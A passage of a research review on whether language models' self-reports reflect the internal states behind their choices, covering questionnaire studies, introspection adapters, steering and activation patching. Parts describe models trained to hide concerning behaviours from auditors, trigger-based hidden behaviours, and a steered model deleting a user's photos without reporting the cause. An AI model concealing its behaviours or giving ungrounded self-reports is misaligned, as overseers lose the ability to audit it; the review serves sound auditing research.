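The main questionnaires asked about the specific task rather than broad traits, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. Each questionnaire had two versions built around opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The researchers ran the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in two separate ones. The separate conversations used the same temperature, random seed and system prompt, but the model could not see its earlier answers.

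The first two columns of figures show the correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last two show the correlation between each measure taken in the shared conversation and the same measure taken separately.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
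| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Big Five questionnaires predicted almost nothing, whether the models answered them in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. Task-specific questionnaires predicted sycophancy well when they shared a conversation with the task, but not at all when they were separate. The models' self-reports about sycophancy stayed fairly consistent between the two setups, so the change was mainly in their behaviour.

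Kocielnik and colleagues explain this as priming. Suppose a model normally defers to a conflicting opinion 30% of the time. A questionnaire about deferring when uncertain leads it to report a stronger intention to defer, and then to defer 60% of the time in the same conversation. The self-report appears to predict the behaviour because the questionnaire has influenced both. In a new conversation, the model goes back to 30%.

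For implicit bias, self-reports and behaviour were still related when measured separately, but stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. An auditor who relied on those stated intentions would therefore be misled. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changed what models say about bias more than it changed their associations.

Honesty was the only task with a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. When the researchers combined the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a positive correlation: Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 0.75 to 0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (from 0.38 to 0.66). Qwen3-235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Assigning the models personas generally made their self-reports more consistent, but the other nine models' self-reports still did not correlate reliably with their behaviour.

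The contrast between tasks is informative, but its exact size is uncertain. There were about 54 observations per model for each task, and they came from repeating two versions of a questionnaire under 27 settings, so they provide less evidence than 54 independent tests would.

### What this implies about timing

The pattern fits the idea that a self-report can predict behaviour when both depend on something fixed by training. A model can then rely on the same weights when it is asked about its honesty and when its honesty is tested, even in separate conversations. It cannot base a self-report on text that appears only in another conversation.

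However, behaviour that depends on context can still be determined before the reply begins. In the sycophancy task, the conflicting opinion is already in the prompt when the model gives its second answer. The end-of-prompt activations might completely determine whether the model switches to that opinion, and a self-report made in a separate conversation could still be wrong because its prompt was different. Separating the conversations changes the model's input without changing when its answer is determined.

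In the implicit-bias result, the behaviour was almost perfectly stable across conversations, yet the self-reports were wrong about its direction. A model may therefore misdescribe even a tendency that is present before every reply. The researchers inferred from the behaviour's stability that training anchors it, but they did not vary the training or examine any activations.

A direct test of timing would measure how settled each choice is at the end of its prompt, for example by resampling replies, and then check whether models report their own more settled choices more accurately. Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment did not measure how settled the choices were.

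### Training models to report hidden behaviours

Plunkett and colleagues improved self-reports by training on correct answers. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this for behaviours that an auditor does not know about. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to each have a known behaviour, then trained a single LoRA adapter that made the copies describe their behaviours. They tested the adapter on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with concerning behaviours that they had learned not to admit. An auditing agent using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But the adapter also produced many false reports, often of behaviours from its own training set.

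Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a separate adapter for each model under audit. They take a direction v for the behaviour from the difference between the model's average end-of-prompt activations on its fine-tuning examples and on neutral prompts. They then train the adapter on general questions, such as whether anything about the model's replies is unusual, with a penalty of

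max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

where h is the activation while the model writes its answer. The penalty disappears once h points far enough along v. Another penalty discourages the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, when it should be describing it.

On seven hidden behaviours and one control in Qwen3-14B, this method had an average hit rate of 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. The share of answers that claimed a distinctive but incorrect behaviour fell from 59% to 29%. The hit rate is generous because it counts a question as a success if any of five sampled answers is right. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, the rate would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

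The reports could repeat the content of the fine-tuning data, so Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a model at five stages of training on one behaviour, switching to French after a rare token. The hit rate was at most 8% while the model had barely learned to switch, and exceeded 50% once it switched reliably. The data were the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned, at least for this behaviour.

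The method requires the model's fine-tuning data, and the researchers have tried it only on behaviours learned from example replies, not through reinforcement learning. Even correct reports often included a made-up condition for triggering the behaviour. The results show that the state at the end of a prompt can supply useful information for a self-report, but the researchers built that connection themselves, so the results do not show that an ordinary self-report uses that state.

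### Why an accurate report may not be grounded

Suppose two models always choose the gamble and always describe themselves as risk-seeking. In the first, one internal state produces both the choice and the description. In the second, fine-tuning changed the choices and the self-description separately. Both models describe themselves accurately, but only the first model's description is grounded in the state that produces its choices.

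Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their results could have come about because training on the choices also taught the models what to report. Random weights rule out guesses based on common sense, and separate conversations prevent the models from inferring the weights from their own choices, but neither control rules out this explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim that Betley and colleagues' result requires privileged access, meaning that the models draw on information about their own internals, but accurate answers alone do not establish this.

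A model may not need access to its activations to do a task built from them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw labelled sentences and had to predict the labels of new ones. The labels came from the model's activations, so success had seemed to show introspection. But simple classifiers that used only the input embeddings did at least as well on one version of the task. In another version, the researchers removed the connection between the labels and the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

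Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its own internal states as such, which is stricter than requiring its reports to be grounded. If the state that leads a model to gamble also makes the word "risk-seeking" more likely, the report is grounded even if the model has no separate representation of that state. But training could also have produced the choice and the report separately. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the state behind the choice and see whether the report changes too.

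## Joint interventions: do self-reports and choices share an internal cause?

According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), a report is grounded only if changing the internal property it describes would change the report. For example, weakening the state behind a model's preference for gambles would also make a grounded self-description less risk-seeking.

An accurate self-report can fail this test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training, without examining its own architecture.

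*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to internal quantities much simpler than a preference, such as how strongly one neuron responded to a given word. The researchers fine-tuned small models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, to report these quantities. On new text, the reports correlated well with the true values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, many reports did not match the new value.

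For example, a neuron might normally have a value of 3 at the word "hello". If the researchers set it to 8, a model giving a grounded report would answer about 8, but a model that had only learned to associate "hello" with 3 would still answer 3. Tang and colleagues call this failure causal bypass. They greatly reduced it by also training the models to report replaced values, which the models could not infer from the text alone.

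Researchers can set a neuron's activation to an exact value, but they can't do the same with a preference. They have to compare the weights that produce choices and self-reports, or steer the model along a direction and measure the effect on both.

### Two checkpoints with similar choices and different reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) compared the weights in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using the task from Plunkett's earlier study. In this task, a model learns the random weights that 100 invented characters give to five attributes, from the characters' choices alone. For example, Gregor Samsa chose between washing machines with attributes such as noise and price. Unlike in the earlier study, they trained LoRA adapters on open-weight models, which they could examine internally.

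To measure what a model had learned about a character, researchers gave it 16 choices between two options and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". They then used logistic regression to estimate the five attribute weights that best explained those probabilities. In separate conversations, they showed the model similar pairs of options, asked it to state the five weights without stating its choice, and averaged 24 such reports.

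If p is the set of intended weights, p̂ the set estimated from choices and p̃ the set the model reports, the two scores are:

decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

report accuracy = corr(p̂, p̃)

Report accuracy measures how closely the model's statements match its actual choices, so a model can score well even if it has not learned the intended weights exactly.

Atkinson and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and all reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, every model except the smallest gave reports more accurate than chance, perhaps because common sense influenced both choices and reports. After training on the random weights, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover its initial accuracy. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, which the researchers cannot fully explain.

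A second training run of the 32-billion-parameter model, with adjusted settings, produced two saved versions with similar decision performance but very different report accuracy. At checkpoint 1000, early in training, decision performance was 0.82 and report accuracy was about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and report accuracy to 0.83, although the training had never included a self-report.

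### Which layers hold the preference

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter in more and more of the model's 64 layers, starting from the first layer in one test and from the last in another. They noted the layer at which each correlation had moved halfway from its starting value to its final value. This layer was five or six layers earlier for the accurate checkpoint than for the inaccurate one. They suggest that the original model already has a way to put preferences into words, but can use it only if the preference information arrives early enough in the network.

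They tested this idea in Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and did not report accurately when all of them were trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate, and decision performance stayed at 0.75 or above. Training only later layers never produced accurate reports. The number of trained layers does not explain the difference, since training the first 20 gave accurate reports while training the last 20 gave an accuracy of about zero.

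This is stronger evidence than the checkpoint comparison, because the researchers controlled where the preference could be stored. In the checkpoints, the shift to earlier layers might have accompanied some other effect of longer training.

A second model family partly supports the result. Among 15 training runs of Google's Gemma 4 models, only runs of the 31-billion-parameter model produced both accurate choices and accurate reports. Unlike in Qwen3-32B, report accuracy did not lag behind choice accuracy. However, the adapter of an accurate 31-billion-parameter model also acted in earlier layers than the adapter of an inaccurate one.

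### Earlier layers are not earlier tokens

"Earlier" here refers to depth in the network, not to position in the text. Every token in the prompt and the reply passes through all 64 layers, early and late. The accurate checkpoint of Qwen3-32B did not make its choice any sooner in the conversation than the other checkpoint. Both gave their choice in the first token of the reply, so the prompt had already fixed the probability of each option.

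The experiments also do not show at which tokens the preference took effect. The adapter was active throughout the prompt and the reply, and the researchers removed or froze it by layer, at all tokens at once.

Information that first appears at layer 49 can influence only the layers above it, both at the same token and at later ones. If the model uses layer 40 to put preferences into words, it can't use that layer to report a preference that first appears at layer 49, even if that preference determined the choice before the first token of the reply.

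Timing also matters because, if a choice forms over several paragraphs, the model starts a new conversation with the same weights but without the phrases that led to the choice. This is true even if the trained preference acted through early layers at every token.

Tang and colleagues varied the layer and token position of the internal quantities in their experiments. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's reports tracked replaced values reasonably well when the values came from an early layer and a token near the question, with a correlation of up to 0.86 for neurons in the second layer. Reports of late-layer values at earlier tokens were no better than chance. This fits how attention works, since a later token can retrieve a late-layer value only in the few layers above that value. A state can therefore exist before the report and still be unavailable to it.

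### Comparing the weights behind choices and reports

If the accurate model uses the same trained weights for its choices and its reports, this should be detectable without reading the reports. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 64 small adapters, each trained on one new character. They added half to the early checkpoint and half to the late one, in 32 pairs matched on character, data and training settings. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well and report accuracy was below 0.3 for the early model and above 0.9 for the late one.

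They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They turned each small adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and calculated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's predictions. They did this once for choices and once for the numbers in the reports. If a_choice and a_report are the two lists of contributions, the attribution similarity is

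similarity = (a_choice · a_report) / (‖a_choice‖ ‖a_report‖)

Suppose an adapter has three parts, which contribute 4, 2 and 0 to the self-reports. If the same parts contribute 5, 1 and 0 to the choices, the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 0.96. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 5 to the choices, the similarity is 0.09, because the choices depend mainly on the third part, which contributes nothing to the reports.

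The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate group, contributions to both reports and choices peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate group, contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but those to choices peaked at layer 49.

The two groups' scores overlapped, with a standard deviation of 0.26 for the accurate reporters and 0.10 for the inaccurate ones. If the scores were normally distributed, about one in six accurate reporters would score below the average inaccurate reporter. The measure therefore distinguishes the groups on average but could misclassify an individual model.

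Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports but low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately through some process unrelated to its choices. In that case, similarity would measure grounding, which is separate from accuracy. But noise in the measure could also produce a low score, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

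Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the weights. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their contribution to one task, switched off all but the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given fraction of the adapter's effect. This supports the claim that their choices and reports rely on more of the same trained weights.

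In this comparison, however, every accurate reporter used the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one used the early checkpoint, so all 32 pairs repeat a contrast between the same two underlying models. Longer training might have increased both report accuracy and attribution similarity without one depending on the other. Comparing the 100 original characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem. There, similarity and report accuracy correlated at only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375), so each explains about 4% of the variance in the other. Each character's report accuracy is a noisy measure because it is a correlation over just five attributes, and this noise may have hidden a stronger relationship. Atkinson and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

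### Steering questionnaires and risky choices

Kocielnik's team had already found that models' answers to risk questionnaires poorly predicted their risk-taking in separate conversations. One possible reason is that the questionnaire and the task put the model in different states. In *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding the same steering direction during both, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

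They measured behaviour with two games. In the Columbia Card Task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and states how many it would turn over. Each safe card earns points, but a loss card brings a penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model states how many times it would pump up a balloon that earns money with each pump but bursts at an unknown point. The researchers did not sample an answer. They calculated the log-odds that the model would choose more than half the maximum, which for the card task is

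log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16)

where k is the number of cards.

One questionnaire asked about 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income on horse races. The other was a standard personality questionnaire that never mentions risk. The researchers scored it by how closely the answers matched the personality profile of people who take more risks.

They built steering directions in nine ways, from four kinds of source. Most methods took the difference between a model's average activations in a risk-seeking and a risk-averse condition. The table shows the median effect of each kind of direction. One unit is the standard deviation of the effects of random directions in the same model. The researchers counted only effects that were larger than 3.5 units and had the intended sign.

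| Source of the direction | Methods | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as to flip as many cards as possible | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality descriptions | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from trait descriptions changed what the models reported but not what they chose. None of the 40 combinations of trait method, model and game passed the threshold for behaviour, while 31 of the 40 corresponding combinations passed the threshold for self-reports. Directions derived from the models' own choices passed the threshold in all 16 behavioural tests but had little effect on questionnaire answers.

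Increasing the steering strength up to eightfold did not make trait directions reliably affect choices. Giving the models the trait descriptions as ordinary prompts had much stronger effects than steering at the standard strength, but it still changed self-reports far more than choices. Weak steering is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

The researchers read every answer from the model's probabilities at the point where it would answer, so all the steered tokens came before the answer. Self-reports and choices can therefore differ before the model writes anything, and a self-report may not reflect a decision even when that decision is made early.

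The balloon results are a less direct guide than the card results to what the models would write. In the balloon task, the models rarely began their reply with a number, so valid answers received only about 4% of the total probability, compared with 98% in the card task. The balloon results still show how steering changed the relative probabilities of those valid answers.

### What the directions represent

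Directions built from task instructions seemed to affect both choices and reports, but much of their effect on choices came from wording about quantities. In the card task, a direction built from instructions to turn over many or few cards, with no mention of risk, had a larger effect than one built from instructions to take or avoid risks. After the researchers removed 12 directions for cues such as quantity and answer format, the task-instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on choices.

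This correction may remove too much. Taking more risk in either game means choosing a larger number, so a model could carry out a risky policy partly by using the concept of quantity. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cues may be part of the intended behaviour.

The directions built from the models' own choices are also hard to interpret as willingness to take risks. To build one, the researchers ranked 32 card-game set-ups by how many cards the model would turn over, then subtracted its average activations in the lower half from those in the upper half. But a model may turn over more cards because a set-up has fewer loss cards or larger rewards, so the direction could represent how favourable the game looks. Directions built in one game also kept only 7% of their effect in the other, which would be surprising if they represented a general willingness to take risks.

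It is therefore less surprising that these directions did not change answers about horse racing. The experiment shows that a direction can control a risky choice without changing answers to a risk questionnaire, but it does not identify a general risk disposition that controls behaviour.

Directions that affected choices were nearly perpendicular to those that affected reports, and removing the components they shared preserved 92% to 102% of their original effects. But choices and reports did depend on some of the same computation. When the researchers removed sets of directions from the model's activations throughout the network, rather than from the steering vector, effects on both fell substantially. They suggest this was partly because the removal disrupted general processes for producing an answer.

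### Setting reports against choices

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction B that changed choices with a direction S that changed self-reports:

v = normalise[(1 − β)B + sβS]

Here β sets the weight of the self-report direction, and s is +1 or −1. When s = +1, both parts push towards risk or both towards caution. When s = −1, they push in opposite directions, so a model might turn over more cards while describing itself as more cautious.

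Choices and reports moved together in 91% of cases when the two parts pushed in the same direction, and moved apart in 77% of cases when the parts pushed in opposite directions. The second figure ranged from 69% in OLMo to 89% in Qwen.

If a single direction u controlled both choices and reports, this should have been impossible. With B = S = u and s = −1, the combined push is (1 − β)u − βu = (1 − 2β)u. Changing β could strengthen, weaken or reverse this push, but choices and reports would still move together.

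However, the result largely follows from the earlier finding that different directions affected choices and reports. If each part of the combination mainly affects one kind of answer, reversing that part should usually reverse only that answer. The percentages also ignore the size of each change. For example, giving more weight to the self-report direction raised the rate of opposition from 66% to 87%, but reduced the average effect in the card task from 42.4 units to 8.8.

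These rates exclude the risk questionnaire for Qwen and OLMo, because the self-report directions did not push answers towards risk in those models. Including them lowers the overall rate from 77% to 70.5%. The rates show that an audit based on a questionnaire could miss a change in behaviour, or detect one that had not occurred. They do not measure how often reports and choices conflict in ordinary use, because the researchers chose each direction for its strong effect on one kind of answer and its small effect on the other.

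### A state that affects choices but goes unreported

In a third experiment, reported in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a state to models and asked them about it directly. Ferrara steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to descriptions of pain. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under this steering, compared with 16% to 29% under steering towards sadness.

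In separate trials, Ferrara steered the models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Because steering can alter a model's words, which might give the answer away, he also showed each model its altered text with the steering off. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. The smaller models almost never named an added emotion except where the altered text alone would have led them to. When he kept the steering on during the question and answer, at about the strength used in the original work on pain, the rate of naming pain rose to at most 1.9%.

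Information about the added states was still present when the models answered. A probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. In the two smaller models, an adapter trained to report the added states identified them correctly on every held-out task, even though the text was identical in all conditions. The original models could therefore have used the information, but their ordinary reports did not reflect it.

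The label may explain part of the result. Under this steering, Qwen and Llama more often completed "I feel" with words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and did not write about physical pain. A model in such a state might reasonably not choose "pain" from a list. But the models also rarely reported any change, so a poor label is not the whole explanation.

### Whether the findings conflict

Atkinson and colleagues found that choices and reports can share trained weights, while Kocielnik and colleagues found that different directions control them. Both findings can be true because the first study trained precise new preferences into models, while the second steered risk tendencies the models already had. Training may create a link between choices and reports that does not otherwise exist. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this as one reason models fine-tuned on risky choices describe themselves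 as risk-seeking.

Model size may matter too. The steering study used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the other study, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the choices, but their reports correlated negatively with those choices. The two studies' results for smaller models therefore agree more closely than their headline findings do.

The self-reports also differed in how closely their subject matched the behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues showed the model two hotels, for example, and asked how heavily it weighted room size or noise when choosing between them. Kocielnik and colleagues compared play in a card game with answers to questions about gambling, dangerous sports and personality. A model could have a consistent way of choosing hotels without a general attitude to risk that governs both skydiving and cards. Singh and colleagues add that the task with invented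 characters tests stable traits rather than the computation behind any single decision.

Choices and self-reports can also share weights without sharing a direction in the activations. A weight matrix's output depends on its input, so it can add one direction when the model makes a choice and another when it writes a report. In the simple risk training that Wang, Engels and colleagues studied, the adapter acted almost like one constant vector, so sharing its weights would also have meant sharing a direction. An adapter that stores different preferences for 100 characters cannot act like one constant vector.

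A more direct test would combine the methods. Researchers could train a preference into a model, find a direction that changes the weight it gives to price in its choices, and check whether steering along that direction changes the reported weight by a similar amount. They could repeat this with preferences stored in early and late layers. If depth matters for the reason Atkinson and colleagues suggest, steering along the same direction should change both choices and reports only when the preference is in the early layers.

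If such a test used one-token answers, it still wouldn't show what happens when a model discusses the £50 and the gamble for a page before recommending one. Both studies of preferences have this limitation because they infer choices from the probabilities of answer tokens.

In one evaluation, Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning before answering. Report accuracy stayed comparatively high throughout training, without the early collapse seen in immediate reports. Writing may have let the model work out preferences that it could not state immediately. But this was a single training run, and they did not check whether the reports after reasoning used the same weights as the choices.

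## What a self-report draws on: stored states, the model's own text, or general knowledge

Suppose a model has just recommended the gamble over the sure £50, and the user asks how confident it was. The model's answer could come from at least five sources:

- A stored state: the network retrieves activations that it computed before or during the recommendation and kept in its KV cache.
- A state formed on request: nothing relevant exists until the network processes the user's question.
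- The visible text: the recommendation contains phrases such as "clearly the better choice", from which any reader could infer confidence.
- A simulation: the network works out what it would choose if it faced the same options again.
- General beliefs: the training data described AI systems as overconfident, so the model describes itself that way.

Any of these could produce an accurate report. To separate two of them, researchers have to change something that matters to only one.

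| Sources to separate | What researchers change | The report should change if it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stored state, state formed on request | Only the activations from before the question | The stored state |
| Stored state, visible text | Earlier activations, with the same words | The stored state |
| Stored state, simulation | A state peculiar to one run, with the same options | The stored state |
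| Stored state, general beliefs | Earlier activations, with the same question | The stored state |
| State formed on request, visible text | Activations from the question onwards, with the same words | The state formed on request |
| State formed on request, simulation | The wording of the question, with the same options | The state formed on request |
| State formed on request, general beliefs | Whether the question is about this model or AI systems in general | The state formed on request |
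| Visible text, simulation | The earlier reply, by inserting an untypical one | The visible text |
| Visible text, general beliefs | The earlier reply, by hiding or editing it | The visible text |
| Simulation, general beliefs | The model's behaviour, by fine-tuning | The simulation |

These tests are harder to run cleanly than they appear in the table. When the network processes the question, it can read the earlier words only through their stored keys and values. Changing these stored activations may therefore change how the network reads those words, as well as any judgement stored alongside them.

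*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria for a report that shows introspective awareness. The first two are accuracy and grounding. The third, internality, requires the state to influence the report inside the network and not through text the model has already written. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires the network to represent the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it answers "I am thinking about love", the answer may not meet this fourth criterion, because the push may have supplied only the last word. The paper's experiments provide only indirect evidence on this criterion.

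### Confidence stored after the answer

The evidence favours a stored state as the source of models' confidence ratings for factual answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions in a few words. They then gave the model the question and its answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a label ending in a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

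If the network works out its confidence only on request, the line break should play no special part. If it stores its confidence with the answer, that information should already be at the line break, whose activations cannot depend on the instructions that follow. Five kinds of intervention tested this:

- Steering towards high or low confidence at the line break moved the rating in the same direction, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it had no effect.
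- In the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which cut confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.
- Replacing the activations at the line break with an average over high-confidence and low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings.
- Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence did not produce these shifts.
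- Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of trials, no more than a control. In a shorter version of the prompt, stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%.

The swaps are the best evidence that the line break carries confidence and not just details of the answer, because the donor trial concerned a different question. The attention results are weaker evidence. With the original, longer instructions, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. But those tokens belong to the request for a rating, so the network could also have used them to work out its confidence afresh. The shorter prompt provides fewer tokens for this, but even there about four in five ratings kept the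 same first token. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant but not the only route.

They found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model. In Magistral, averaging the activations at the line break had no clear effect, apparently because the reasoning text held the same information in other places.

The stored state contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures based on those probabilities explained a combined 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Even with this extra information, the ratings were slightly worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUC 0.71 versus 0.75).

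Steering, patching and averaging at the last token before the answer had no effect on the confidence rating. Steering at the first token of the answer had no effect either, but steering at the last token of the answer changed the rating. The confidence that Gemma reports therefore seems to form while it writes the answer and to be an assessment of an answer it has already given, so it cannot have caused that answer. If the same holds for the gamble, a model could give a grounded report of its confidence that contains no information about how settled the choice was at the end of the prompt.

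### Ratings of happiness and interest

Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked whether models can also report states such as happiness. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct held 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday topics with a simulated user. After each turn, Martorell asked it in a separate copy of the conversation to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. With greedy decoding, the model gave almost the same number every time, so Martorell used the average over the probabilities of the ten digits:

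r = Σ i · p(i)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 7.4, whereas greedy decoding would return 7.

The first version of the study compared these ratings with probe readings taken from the model's previous reply, before the question appeared. The correlations ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Steering the model along each probe's direction also changed the matching rating. Martorell concluded that small models can track their own emotive states during a conversation, and that for some states this ability grows with model size.

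The current version, retitled *Don't Ask*, reverses much of this. It covers eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, with 100 conversations each, and reads the probes both before the question and at the token where the model begins its answer. The ratings followed the later reading much more closely, with an association of 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for the earlier one. Asking the question shifted the state that the probes measured. The ratings also did not specifically follow the state they named, and larger models did no better.

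A user who asks a model how interested it is may therefore be measuring a state that the question has just produced. This undermines the first version's proposal to monitor a model's states by asking it for ratings. The steering result doesn't support that proposal either, because steering that stays on while the model processes the question changes the state during the question as well as the state before it.

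Even the later reading is hard to interpret, because the network computes the rating from the activations at that token, so a probe there may partly detect the number the model is about to write. The correlation at that point, averaged over the eight models, was 0.44 for happiness and 0.39 for interest, but only 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity.

The contrast with confidence may arise because an assessment of an answer could help determine what a model writes next, for example whether it adds a correction. A stored record of how happy the model is would be less useful in a conversation about meal planning. Neither study tested this explanation, and their methods differed, since Martorell did not swap stored states between conversations.

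### Accepting words as intended

A question about whether a model meant to say something refers to its state before the reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey uses such questions to test whether Claude models consult their earlier activations. Lindsey gave the models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it. When Lindsey then asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually answered that it was an accident.

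Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a direction for "bread" to the activations at the sentence before the inserted reply. With this change, the models more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect in Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. The effect was larger in Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the other models, many of which also showed it to some degree.

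Planting an unrelated word controlled for the disturbance itself. Planting "bread" only after the inserted reply, at the question about intention, did not have a similar effect. This suggests that the models compare a reply with activations from before it. The resulting report is based on those activations but is inaccurate, because the model did not produce the word.

It is less clear that the activations represent an intention. Planting "bread" in the activations at the sentence may make the sentence seem to be about bread. The model could then accept "bread" by working out afresh which word the sentence suggests, without retrieving any earlier plan. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy out the sentence, but a model can copy words correctly while associating them with something new. The paper describes a range of possibilities between recomputing a reply from the raw input and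 retrieving a stored intention. The experiment is evidence against the first extreme, but it doesn't establish the second.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for stored intentions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used pairs of prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and the same request about haggis. In 50 sampled replies to each of eight open-ended prompts, the instruction-tuned model chose far fewer topics than its base model, so its choice of food was often nearly certain at the end of the prompt.

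The researchers then told the model to answer and afterwards judge whether someone had inserted the opening of its answer. They replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from the paired prompt, leaving the model's answer untouched:

- When the model had freely chosen a food, replacing the open-ended request's cache with the haggis one could make it report an insertion that had not happened. This worked in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the swap.
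- When the researchers had inserted an opening about haggis, the same replacement made the model stop reporting it. In the five subjects tested, the probability of the correct verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one subject and below 0.01 in the others.

The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer. This suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict, using material stored before the answer. So a report can combine two of the five sources, with the evidence stored early and the judgement formed on request.

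Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored material as the model's intention, but their swap also replaces the request. With the haggis prompt's cache, an answer about pizza doesn't do what the user apparently asked, while an answer that opens with haggis does. The model could reach both verdicts by comparing the answer with the request, without any record of what it had planned. A cleaner test would swap caches between two wordings of the same open-ended request that name no food but lead the model to different ones.

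### Recognising its own writing

Models also behave differently when the text they are continuing is their own. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this with entropy, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39 nats, and if one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, H is 0.06 nats.

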